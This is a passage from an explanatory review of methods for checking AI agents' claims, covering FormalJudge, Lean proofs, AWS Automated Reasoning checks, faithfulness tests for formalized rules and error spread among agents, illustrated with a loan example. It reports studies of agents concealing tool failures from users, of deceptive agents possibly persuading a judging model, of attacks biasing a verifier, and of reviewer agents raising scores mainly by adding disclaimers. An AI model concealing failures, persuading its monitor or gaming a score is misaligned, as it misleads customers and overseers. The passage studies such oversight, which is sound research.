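EG-VAR takes its facts from tools that read a table. For many questions about an agent's work, such as whether it told a customer about a problem, there is no such table. For these questions, *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) turns the agent's log into simple facts. Software reads structured fields such as prices directly, and a model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest, such as "Did tools encounter errors?" A solver then combines the facts according to formal rules.

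In one example, an agent must book a trip within an $800 budget, with a hotel check-in no earlier than the traveller's arrival. The extracted facts are a total cost of $750, an arrival on 16 March and a hotel check-in on 15 March. The solver correctly concludes that the booking meets the budget but breaks the date rule. If the model had misread the arrival date as 15 March, the solver would have approved the booking with equal certainty.

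Zhou and colleagues compared this method with simply asking the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for a verdict. They used logs from seven agent models.

| Test | Model's own verdict correct | FormalJudge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 53% to 72% | 72% to 84% |
| Broken customer requirements | 59% to 74% | 64% to 82% |
| Concealed failures | 61% to 71% | 90% to 97% |

The average gain was 16.6 percentage points, which supports splitting a complicated judgment into simple questions. But Zhou and colleagues also promise "mathematical guarantees", and the verdict on unsafe behaviour was still wrong in 16% to 28% of cases. They trace the remaining errors mainly to the steps that a model performs. They also describe the method as immune to persuasion by deceptive agents. That is true of the solver, but the model that answers the yes-or-no questions still reads what the agent wrote, so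 it could be persuaded.

The accuracy figures depend on labels that models produced. According to the main text, the correct verdicts came from a majority vote of three models, including Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge. The appendices describe the labels differently for each test, with Opus 4.5 alone supplying those for customer requirements. If Opus 4.5 made the same error as judge and as labeller, the error would count as a correct answer.

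For concealed failures, the labels came from the experiment's design. The researchers broke the agent's tools and labelled a full answer deceptive if it didn't mention the fault. These labels depend less on the models, and Opus's judgments matched 98.2% of them in a sample of 100. However, one of FormalJudge's rules finds deception when a tool had an error, the answer was substantive and the agent disclosed no problem. This rule nearly repeats the definition of the label, so the high scores are weak evidence that FormalJudge can detect kinds of deception its rules don't describe.

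### A correct proof from the wrong income

The loan example shows what a proof checker would accept. In Lean, the claim that the applicant meets the debt limit can look like this:

```
theorem meets_limit (income debts : Nat)
    (h1 : income = 4000)   -- from the payroll query
    (h2 : debts = 1600)    -- from the credit report query
    : 100 * debts ≤ 43 * income := by omega
```

The last line compares 100 × 1,600 = 160,000 with 43 × 4,000 = 172,000, and Lean's "omega" tactic finds the proof by arithmetic. Lean accepts the theorem, which is true whatever the applicant earns because its conclusion is conditional on an income of 4,000. With the real income of 3,400, the right-hand side would be 146,200, and no proof would exist.

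An EG-VAR proof would state the conclusion without the "if". The tool layer would supply the fact that the payroll table lists 4,000, and a lift would turn this into the statement that the applicant earns 4,000. If a payroll clerk typed the wrong number, the lift is false for this applicant. The system would then label a false conclusion VERIFIED, even though the proof contains no error.

The lift at least puts the risky assumption in one place, where an auditor can test it on a sample. The lender could also choose a narrower lift, so that the proof covers only the income and debts on record.

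### Whether the text says what Lean proved

The sentence a reader sees can differ in meaning from the theorem that was proved. EG-VAR avoids one source of error by taking the answer directly from the accepted proof, so no model has to retype it. But the number 34 from the Inquisition table means little without the question it answers. If an agent writes that Córdoba "executed 34 more people than Valencia", the sentence is false even though the number has a valid proof. Nineteen of Córdoba's executions were in effigy, so it executed only 15 more people in person.

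In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes checking numbers when they are displayed. The model gives each number a reference to a record, such as the official figure of 5.7% for Philippine economic growth in 2024. The software that displays the text, called the renderer, compares the number with the record and adds a verification mark if they match. Because the renderer adds the mark, a model can't fake one by typing a tick or the word "verified". Numbers without a valid reference appear unmarked.

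The operator decides whether a match must be exact or can be a rounded value or an approximation introduced by a word such as "about". This choice can affect a loan decision. Debts of 1,736 and an income of 4,000 give a ratio of 43.4%, which is over the limit. If the operator allows rounding to whole numbers, the renderer would mark "43%" as verified, and the applicant would appear to pass. A lender should require exact values wherever a number decides whether someone meets a limit.

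The renderer also doesn't check the words around a number. In "The applicant owes 4,000", the number could refer to the applicant's income record and still get its mark. A reader could catch the mistake by opening the record's details, but a reader who trusts the mark has little reason to do so. Solatorio warns that users may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer, although the method doesn't cover reasoning, non-numeric facts or whether the dataset is accurate.

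Labels for whole answers carry a similar risk. Koomullil proposes an "assurance card" for each answer, with a verdict such as "certified" and fields for the evidence, its age and any unchecked steps. The design is not yet part of the compiled software. Its built-in consistency check would allow a "certified" verdict even if the card had expired or some of the answer's claims were contested. The check leaves those matters to the recipient's policy, so a recipient who reads only the verdict would miss them.

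For a loan decision, the safest option is a fixed sentence with blanks for the proved values, such as "Recorded monthly debts of 1,600 are 40% of the monthly income of 4,000 shown in the payroll record of 3 March." People check the wording against the theorem in advance, and software can then fill in the blanks without a model. If an agent instead writes "You can comfortably afford this loan", it makes a claim about the applicant's rent, savings and future income, which Lean has not checked.

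## Turning regulations into formal rules

In a proof about the 43% limit, the limit is a formula, but a lender starts from a written policy. Someone has to decide what the policy's words mean before a computer can check anything. Suppose the pay slip in the loan example is genuine, and its 4,000 consists of 3,400 in basic pay and 600 in overtime. The applicant's debt payments are 1,600 a month. The policy caps debt payments at 43% of "monthly income" and doesn't mention overtime.

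| Reading of "monthly income" | Income | Ratio | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pay plus this month's overtime | 4,000 | 40.0% | Yes |
| Basic pay only | 3,400 | 47.1% | No |
| Basic pay plus average overtime over two years, here 300 | 3,700 | 43.2% | No |

A proof checker can apply any of these readings without error, but it can't determine which one is correct. A mistranslated rule affects every application it covers, whereas the formalization errors that Ren found each affected one question.

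### From an English policy to a Lean check

Rashie's Lean-Agent Protocol translates a firm's rules in advance and then applies them to every action an agent proposes. For a trading firm, it works as follows:

1. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital.
2. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean.
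3. Lean compiles the code. If it reports an error, Aristotle revises the translation. The system stores the version that compiles.
4. Later, an agent proposes a trade, such as buying 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. Software intercepts the request and collects the facts that the rule mentions.
5. The software turns the trade into a conjecture, which is a statement that this trade complies with the stored rules.
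6. Lean tries to prove the conjecture. The trade goes ahead if it succeeds. Otherwise the system blocks the trade and logs the reason.

The check blocks any trade that lacks a proof, which is a safe default. The method suits numerical limits. If the firm has $50 million available and its limit rules out a $6 million trade, the check stops that trade however good the agent's reasons sound. The check still needs the right figure for the firm's capital. For an order at the market price, it also needs an estimate of the price, because nobody knows the exact price until the trade has happened.

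Even this short rule can be read in two ways, and a formal version of either would compile. Two trades of $4 million each comply if the limit applies to single trades, but the second trade breaks the rule if the limit applies to the day's total.

Rashie claims that the finished system would do far more than enforce numerical limits and would leave a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". But the US securities rule that the paper discusses most requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and no calculation can determine what is reasonable.

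The paper reports no tests of its own. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check is the average time to evaluate an access request in Cedar, a language AWS uses for access permissions. Proving that a trade complies is a different task. As evidence of Aristotle's ability, the paper cites its solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which measures how well it proves theorems rather than how well it reads policies. Rashie concedes that the translation is the system's main weakness, since Lean enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. The proposed first phase of deployment would compare Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers, which would supply the error rate an assessor most needs.

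When the system refuses a customer's application, another model turns Lean's error message into a plain-language explanation. Rashie calls this a one-to-one translation, but Lean doesn't check the explanation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a similar design for checking agents' tool calls in Lean, makes the more careful claim that its guarantees hold relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

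### How AWS turns a policy into logic

AWS sells such a service, the Automated Reasoning checks introduced earlier. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works. Software splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each into variables and rules. The software then merges variables with similar descriptions to avoid duplicates. A lender should check the result, because merging "gross income" with "net income" would change many decisions.

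People can review the rules before use. The service displays them in structured English, tests them on examples, and warns of contradictions. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, it also produces a fidelity report, which links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how well the rules cover the document.

A rule for the loan example might look like this:

```
(=> (<= (* 100 monthlyDebt) (* 43 monthlyIncome)) meetsLimit)
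```

The rule states that an applicant whose debts are at most 43% of income meets the limit, but not that other applicants fail. If a chatbot says that an applicant at 47% meets the limit, this rule alone doesn't contradict the answer. The lender needs another rule stating that applicants above 43% fail, and a reader who knows what the policy means can easily overlook that it's missing.

When a chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims. A solver then compares these with the rules and returns one of several results.

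| Result | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Ratio of 40%, "meets the limit" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Ratio of 40%, "fails the limit" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "Meets the limit", with no income given |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Income both 3,400 and 4,000 |
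| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about the meaning | One model counts overtime, another doesn't |

An and colleagues use a park's admission policy to show how the solver can find cases that a reader misses. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that this isn't enough. Admission costs $35.75 without credits, but visitors can buy credits at a discount, and the solver finds that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the cost down to about $35.34. Two older Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

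The solver's verdict depends on how the system translated one phrase. The policy applies a 10% tax to "the final expense", and the formal version applies the tax to what the visitor pays after using the discounted credits. If the park instead taxes the full fee of $38.125, the cheapest visit costs $35.75 and the chatbot was right.

According to AWS, a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service might return a valid result for this claim if no variable records whether the note is fake. It would probably list the fake note as untranslated, so a lender's software should treat untranslated text as a warning. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to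 block the answer.

### What the 99% figure counts

When AWS launched the service, it claimed up to 99% verification accuracy (*Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*). An and colleagues report a similar figure for "soundness", which they define as 1 minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. Those decisions include every answer the system declined to approve, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%.

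On a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic, the strictest setting required three translations to agree. It approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 of 179 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| AWS checks, one translation | 98.4% | 27 of 344 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
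| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 35 of 435 | 8.0% | 35.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 of 671 | 7.3% | 55.0% |

The residual error at the strictest setting was thus 5.6%, and the 99.4% comes partly from the method approving very few answers. The model with extended thinking approved more than three times as many valid answers, and its residual error was only slightly higher. With so few approvals, the difference in error could be due to chance. But the formal method also shows which rules support an approval, so an auditor can check them.

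Requiring agreement between translations removed some errors, but if all three models misread "income" in the same way, the system reports full confidence.

### Testing whether a translation is faithful

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) studies formal statements that compile, and can often be proved, but mean something different from the original. One of its examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a highest value. A correct translation says that there is some point where the function's value is at least as high as at every point. If the translator swaps the order of "some" and "every", the statement says only that for every point there is some point where the value is at least as high. Lean also accepts a proof of this version, which is trivially true because the value at each point is as high as itself.

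A compliance rule can go wrong in the same way. "For every loan there is an officer who approves it" is a normal control, but "There is an officer who approves every loan" requires a single officer to approve them all.

Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing a translation by its consequences. A model reads the original sentence and writes probes, which are statements that should or shouldn't follow from it, or that would be enough to prove it. Some probes target common mistakes, such as a dropped condition. Lean then tries to prove the links between the translation and the probes, and software compares the results with the model's predictions. For the loan rule, a probe might be that an applicant who earns 3,400 and pays 3,000 towards debts each month fails. A translation that compared monthly debts with yearly income would let this applicant pass, so the probe would expose the mistake.

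The tests used more than 2,100 pairs of mathematical statements and Lean translations, and many of the translations contained deliberate errors. The method caught 89.6% of the faulty translations at settings that wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful ones. Asking a language model to judge caught 63.3%, and checking whether Lean could prove the statement caught 41.2%. Checking only that the code compiled caught 11.4%, although the abstract mistakenly reports 41.2% for this check.

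In a separate set of translations by a model, 19.4% were unfaithful. At that rate, 1,000 translations would include 194 unfaithful ones. If the detection rates carried over, the method would miss about 20 of them and accept about 802 translations in total, so about 2.5% of the accepted translations would be wrong. Results may be worse for policies than for mathematics, where terms have agreed definitions. A model that misreads "income" would also base its probes on that misreading. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which translations experts should review first, not to replace the experts.

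*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a different check on 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's wildlife code. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the faulty step and tries to repair it.

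When a separate model compared the English texts, rules that still failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. So the check is useful, but Amrollahi and colleagues warn that passing doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. If a model translates "income" as basic pay, the English version will say "basic pay", and the second formal version will match the first even though the policy said "income". The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking meaning "an open challenge".

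### When the prose says more than the proof

A dispute in mathematics shows that a correct theorem can come with an explanation that nobody has checked. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a long proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two.

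The Lean theorem is still valid, but the prose states some intermediate results in a stronger form than the Lean code proves. One estimate in the prose bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the bounded quantity has, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five. Another estimate has a different formula in Lean, supported by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean code doesn't verify the prose, so mathematicians have to review it in the usual way. They don't claim that the prose is wrong.

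They also show how such a mismatch can arise. They gave a chatbot a false proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct ones are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the conclusion even though the original argument was false.

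In the loan example, Lean may correctly prove that an applicant fails the limit, while the letter gives a missed card payment as the reason. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal needs to check those reasons separately.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. The task is harder than the halting problem, the best-known problem that no computer can solve in general. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but a lender can still settle what one policy means by "monthly income".

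### Why legal language resists translation

Some legal terms have no complete definition to translate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover roller skates. A lending policy that counts overtime if it has a "reasonable" prospect of continuing has the same problem. A nurse with five years of steady overtime clearly qualifies, but someone with eight months of it might not.

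Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a law whose content is fixed in advance takes more work to write, but less to apply, than one whose content is decided case by case. A lender that replaces "reasonable" with "at least 24 months of overtime" gets a rule that software can check, but it also turns away a nurse with 23 months, whom a loan officer might have accepted. The program applies the new rule correctly, but the lender has to defend the change of policy.

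Exceptions cause a different problem. If overtime counts under one rule but not under another that applies after an employer has announced cuts, the two rules contradict each other in ordinary logic whenever both apply. A human reader understands that the exception overrides the general rule.

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned much of a British citizenship law into rules in the programming language Prolog. The law presumes, for example, that an abandoned newborn found in the country qualifies for citizenship unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog can express such presumptions because it can treat a statement as false when it finds no proof of it. The Act also uses terms such as "good character", which a program can only leave for a person to judge. Philip Leith objected in the same year that legal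 rules have no fixed meaning for programmers to copy, because courts keep interpreting them.

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, has built-in support for exceptions to rules. Lawyers and programmers work together to write the code for each provision next to its text. When two exceptions apply and the law doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. The designers translated the French rules on family benefits and found an error in the government's official calculator. This is good evidence that careful translation by people can improve on existing practice, at least for laws that mostly describe a calculation.

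Conflicts are particularly dangerous in a system that requires a proof, because a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose this applicant's income is 4,000 under the lender's handbook and 3,400 under a branch manual, and a programmer enters both as axioms. Lean can then prove both that the applicant meets the limit and that the applicant fails it. Lean doesn't check whether axioms are consistent, so a gate that approves whatever it can prove would let any loan through. AWS's service looks for such contradictions, and AWS warns that documents with contradictory statements or nested conditions may not translate cleanly.

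Laws and policies also change. If the lender lowers its limit from 43% to 40% on 1 July, earlier proofs remain correct but apply to the old rule. The system has to apply the right version to an application made in June and decided in July, and the rule for choosing that version may be in a separate transitional provision.

### Whether models can tell which rules a program can check

One sensible response is to let software check the precise rules and send the rest to a person or a model. This requires sorting the rules first, and *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can do that. A program can check whether a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgment. Many rules include both kinds of requirement. If a firm must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can count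 the days but can't decide which conflicts are material.

Rhodes collected 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working credit agent. Four models labelled each condition as checkable or needing judgment, and repeated the task with different instructions and wordings. This gave about 22,000 labels.

On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 231 conditions from regulatory text, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The most serious mistake is to label a condition that requires judgment as checkable by a program, because the program then certifies something nobody has assessed. The table shows how often each model made this mistake.

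| Model | Regulatory text (78 judgments) | Credit agent's rules (24 judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so testing models on one kind of text wouldn't show which is safe for the other. These four models are no longer current, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, at 41% and 92%.

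The percentages for the credit agent are rough. They are based on 24 rules, and 20 of those combine a checkable part with a judgment, which makes the error rates look higher. Models also supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. The disagreement doesn't depend on those labels, and it was similar on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted independently.

On regulatory text, 97% of the conditions that all four models called checkable were checkable. But accepting a condition only when all four agreed found only about a fifth of the checkable ones. On the credit agent's rules, the models made the same mistakes as one another, and 83% of the accepted conditions were checkable.

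Rhodes therefore adds a test of the check. A model writes the check, and software accepts it only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, responds when those fields change, and gives the same result after rewording. For example, one of the credit agent's rules forbids it to record a customer's consent without obtaining it. The agent fills in the record's consent field, so a check that reads this field would rely only on the agent's own claim. The test accepted 20 of the 73 rules, and 3 of those needed judgment. Unanimous agreement had accepted 41, of which 7 needed judgment. The test mostly makes the system more cautious, and Rhodes acknowledges that an accepted check may still cover only part of its rule.

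### Rules that start with an expert

The alternative is for people to settle what the rules mean before any agent runs. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which a human expert writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, events and roles in a field and how they relate. A language model then derives the agents' roles and a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Agents can only propose changes. A central program approves a change if it preserves every invariant, and records each decision in a log that nobody can alter.

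Sterling designed this for drug-test billing in Arizona's public health programme. The programme covers different numbers of detailed tests depending on how long a patient has gone without a positive result. One patient with more than 90 clear days has a detailed test on 23 March, which is negative. On 26 March a simple test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test. The billing agent's records still show more than 90 clear days, and on that basis the programme would pay. But the positive result has moved the patient into a group covered for only one detailed test every seven days, so the programme won't pay. A central program that reads the billing, laboratory and clinical records together can detect that the new test isn't covered.

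Sterling proves that the system preserves its invariants whatever the agents propose, but also states that the system will enforce an invariant that misstates the real policy. A translation step remains because the expert writes only the ontology, and a model derives the invariants from it. Sterling suggests that a person follow a case from start to finish and look for forbidden changes that no invariant blocks.

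The main burden is expert time. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) lists the usual drawbacks of existing rule-based systems: people have to write every rule by hand, and experts have to maintain them. Sterling has used ontologies to derive agents in seven fields and calls this a small sample. The sample supports the claim that the method is workable, but it provides no error rate to compare with that of automatic translation.

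For the lender, an expert would record basic pay and overtime as separate concepts and decide which overtime counts. An auditor could then find that decision in one place and question it. The expert may still overlook an applicant with two part-time jobs, whose extra hours in one reduce the hours in the other. When the lender changes its overtime policy, the expert has to revise the ontology and recheck the derived rules.

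## What happens when agents build on each other's claims

After an expert has settled what counts as income, the debt limit still has to be applied to figures that agents pass to one another. In the loan example, the second agent never sees a pay slip, and the third sees only a ratio. A vendor may be able to show that each agent does its job correctly, but the assessor then has to work out whether this makes the final letter true.

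### When separate guarantees combine

The letter is true if every premise from outside the system is true and every step is valid, meaning that true inputs always give a true output. The first agent's output is then true, so the second agent starts from true inputs and also produces a true output, and so on down a chain of any length. For the same reason, sound token filters remain sound when a system combines them.

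Two conditions are easy to overlook. First, the receiver has to understand a message as the sender meant it. If the first agent reports income after tax and the second treats it as income before tax, the ratio is wrong even though the division is right. Second, the claims must not support each other in a circle. Suppose the first agent accepts 4,000 because the customer database lists it, but the same agent entered that figure last month. The two records then agree even though nobody has checked what the employer pays.

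### One false premise, three correct agents

Suppose the applicant earns 3,400 and submits a forged pay slip for 4,000.

| Agent | What it guarantees | What it reports | Guarantee kept? | Report true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The figure matches the slip | Income is 4,000 | Yes | No, it is 3,400 |
| Second | The division is right for the figures received | Ratio is 40% | Yes | No, it is about 47% |
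| Third | The verdict follows from the ratio received | Applicant meets the limit | Yes | No |

The chain fails at the first handover because the first agent guarantees that the figure matches the payslip, but the second needs it to match the applicant's actual pay. An assessor can find such gaps by comparing what the sender guarantees with what the receiver assumes at each handover.

An agent may shorten "The pay slip shows 4,000" to "income: 4,000", and later agents then can't tell that the figure is only what the pay slip shows. EG-VAR preserves a warning by not letting a conclusion have a higher grade than its weakest premise, provided the premise was graded correctly.

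A false figure can also spread to other decisions. If three more agents use the same income to set a card limit, price an insurance policy and write a risk report, the lender has four wrong results. A reviewer might mistake their consistency for confirmation.

### Twenty steps at 99%

Agents also make mistakes of their own. If a job takes twenty steps, each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18 jobs in every 100 would contain at least one error. For 99% of jobs to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

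If errors at different steps are not independent, the share of error-free files could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no file has more than one error, and 99% if every step fails on the same difficult files. Errors that fall on the same files therefore raise the share of error-free files, but they make cross-checking less effective.

The calculation counts files with any error, including errors too small to change the result. A later agent may also correct a mistake. If a check after each step caught 90% of the errors, about 98% of files would end up with no errors.

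*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation for networks. An agent stays right only if it makes no error itself and adopts none from the agents it listens to. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of making an error itself and listens to two others, each wrong 5% of the time, whose errors it adopts half the time. Its total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.975 × 0.975, or about 5.9%. The formula assumes that the sources of error are independent, which they wouldn't be if both other agents had read the same forged slip.

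Lin and colleagues' system estimates these risks from the agents' role descriptions and connections, before the agents send any messages. It gave a faulty agent a higher risk score than a sound one 84.6% of the time. The scores could help a designer decide where to put checks, but they can't show whether a particular claim is true.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

The usual remedy is to have several agents do the same work and compare their answers. If three agents each misread 10% of pay slips independently, the majority will be wrong on at most 2.8% of them. But if all three misread the same slips in the same way, the majority will be wrong on 10%, and the lender pays for two extra agents that don't improve accuracy.

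Language models learn from much of the same public text, and developers often build new models from older ones, so some overlap in their errors is likely. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
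|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But it also depended on the models, and on the HuggingFace data it was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models are now old, but this trend gives little reason to expect newer ones to make more independent errors.

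Buying models from two vendors doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared errors also affect systems in which one model judges another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, the judging model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A vendor that uses one model to measure another's accuracy could therefore get an inflated figure.

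When one agent checks another's work, an assessor should measure how many of the first agent's actual mistakes the checker catches. Suppose the first agent is wrong on 2% of files, and the checker catches 95% of errors that testers planted at random but only half of the agent's own. The error rate after checking is then 1%, not the 0.1% an assessor would calculate from the planted errors.

### How false claims spread through a group

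Agents that read each other's answers can also pick up errors they wouldn't have made alone. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds. Two were based on GPT-5.3, two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two on Qwen3.8-Max. In each round, each agent saw the question and its neighbours' previous answers.

One of the study's two measures of spread is the amplification factor, which is the agents' combined hallucination rate in the last round divided by their combined rate in the first. An agent's hallucination rate is the share of its claims that are both unsupported and incorrect. A factor of 1.34 means that the combined rate grew by 34%.

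The reproduction number takes its name from epidemiology, where it is the average number of people one patient infects. Jamshidi estimates the probability that each agent will adopt a claim from each neighbour, adds up these probabilities for each agent and averages the totals. With a reproduction number of 1.08, 100 false claims would lead to about 108 copies in the next round, while at 0.81 they would lead to 81 and gradually die out.

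The defence gives less weight to agents with a record of false claims, has an external verifier check claims, and disconnects an agent if its hallucination rate exceeds 20%. The main comparison took place under attack.

| Measure | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Reproduction number | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Hallucination rate | 11.8% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 86.7% |

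With the defence, the reproduction number implies that false claims die out, but the amplification factor shows that the hallucination rate still rose by 8%. This may be because agents keep producing new errors while old ones fade. The formula for the reproduction number uses the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the agents and their positions in the network, but not whether the claim is false. A defence could therefore lower the number by making agents ignore true claims too, although the rise in accuracy suggests that this defence did more than that.

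Without an attacker, the amplification factor was 0.94 even with no defence, so false claims became slightly rarer. The worst attack biased the verifier towards accepting unsupported claims, and the hallucination rate rose from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth. When 30% of the verifier's decisions were randomly disturbed, the defended group's hallucination rate was 11.9%, no better than with no defence.

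Mixing models didn't help much. Without the defence, six DeepSeek agents had a hallucination rate of 8.8%, six Qwen agents 10.4% and six GPT agents 14.8%. The mixed group's rate was 11.8%, close to the average of the three, so a lender would have done better with six DeepSeek agents.

These figures are rough because the paper's tables disagree in places. For example, one gives a reproduction number of 0.34 without an attack, and another gives 0.04. In the published algorithm, the verifier that guides the defence also supplies the hallucination rates, so any false claim it misses doesn't count in the results. Human reviewers agreed with about 93% of the 1,000 verifier decisions they checked.

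### Errors in chains of agents

A related study, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), seems to find the opposite. It tested 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote an improved answer. In the longer chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, on a scale where 0 is best, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

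Tracking individual claims from one agent to the next helps explain how both could fall.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Later agents corrected many errors, but they also deleted claims and damaged some true ones. A single agent that could look up documents had a hallucination score of 0.352, worse than the chain's, but its accuracy of 81.5% was higher.

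Some of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The reported averages are exactly what they would be if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, and LLaMA had the best score. In a separate test of different orders, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, worse than the roughly 0.27 for chains ending with LLaMA. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so seeing earlier answers does seem to have helped, but by less than the main result suggests.

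Jamshidi and colleagues also injected factual errors into early answers in some chains to see whether later agents would correct them, but they report no separate results for these chains. The study therefore supports the claim that agents can correct ordinary mistakes, but does not show how often they catch planted ones.

The two studies are compatible, because false claims also became rarer in the six-agent group when nobody was attacking it. Neither result carries over easily to the loan example. An agent's training may enable it to correct a false statement about photosynthesis, but it doesn't cover this applicant's income. A later agent therefore has no basis for changing 4,000 to 3,400 unless it can consult another source.

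### Reviewers that add disclaimers

*Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes an early experiment that supported using several agents. The experiment dates from January 2025, and Gosmar and Dahl have since corrected it. A language model generated 310 prompts about invented subjects, such as a lost library containing writings by extraterrestrials. A GPT-3.5 agent, told never to add a disclaimer, answered each prompt. Two GPT-4o agents, told to add disclaimers wherever the content was speculative, then revised the answer in turn, and another GPT-4o agent scored all the versions.

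The score improved on 302 of the 310 prompts. Apparent factual claims and references to evidence worsen an answer's score, while disclaimers and statements that the content is fictional improve it. Almost all of the improvement came from these disclaimers and statements. The density of factual claims barely fell, and references to supposed evidence rose slightly. The original paper used the wrong sign for one component of the score and reported gains of up to 2,737%, which the corrected version withdraws.

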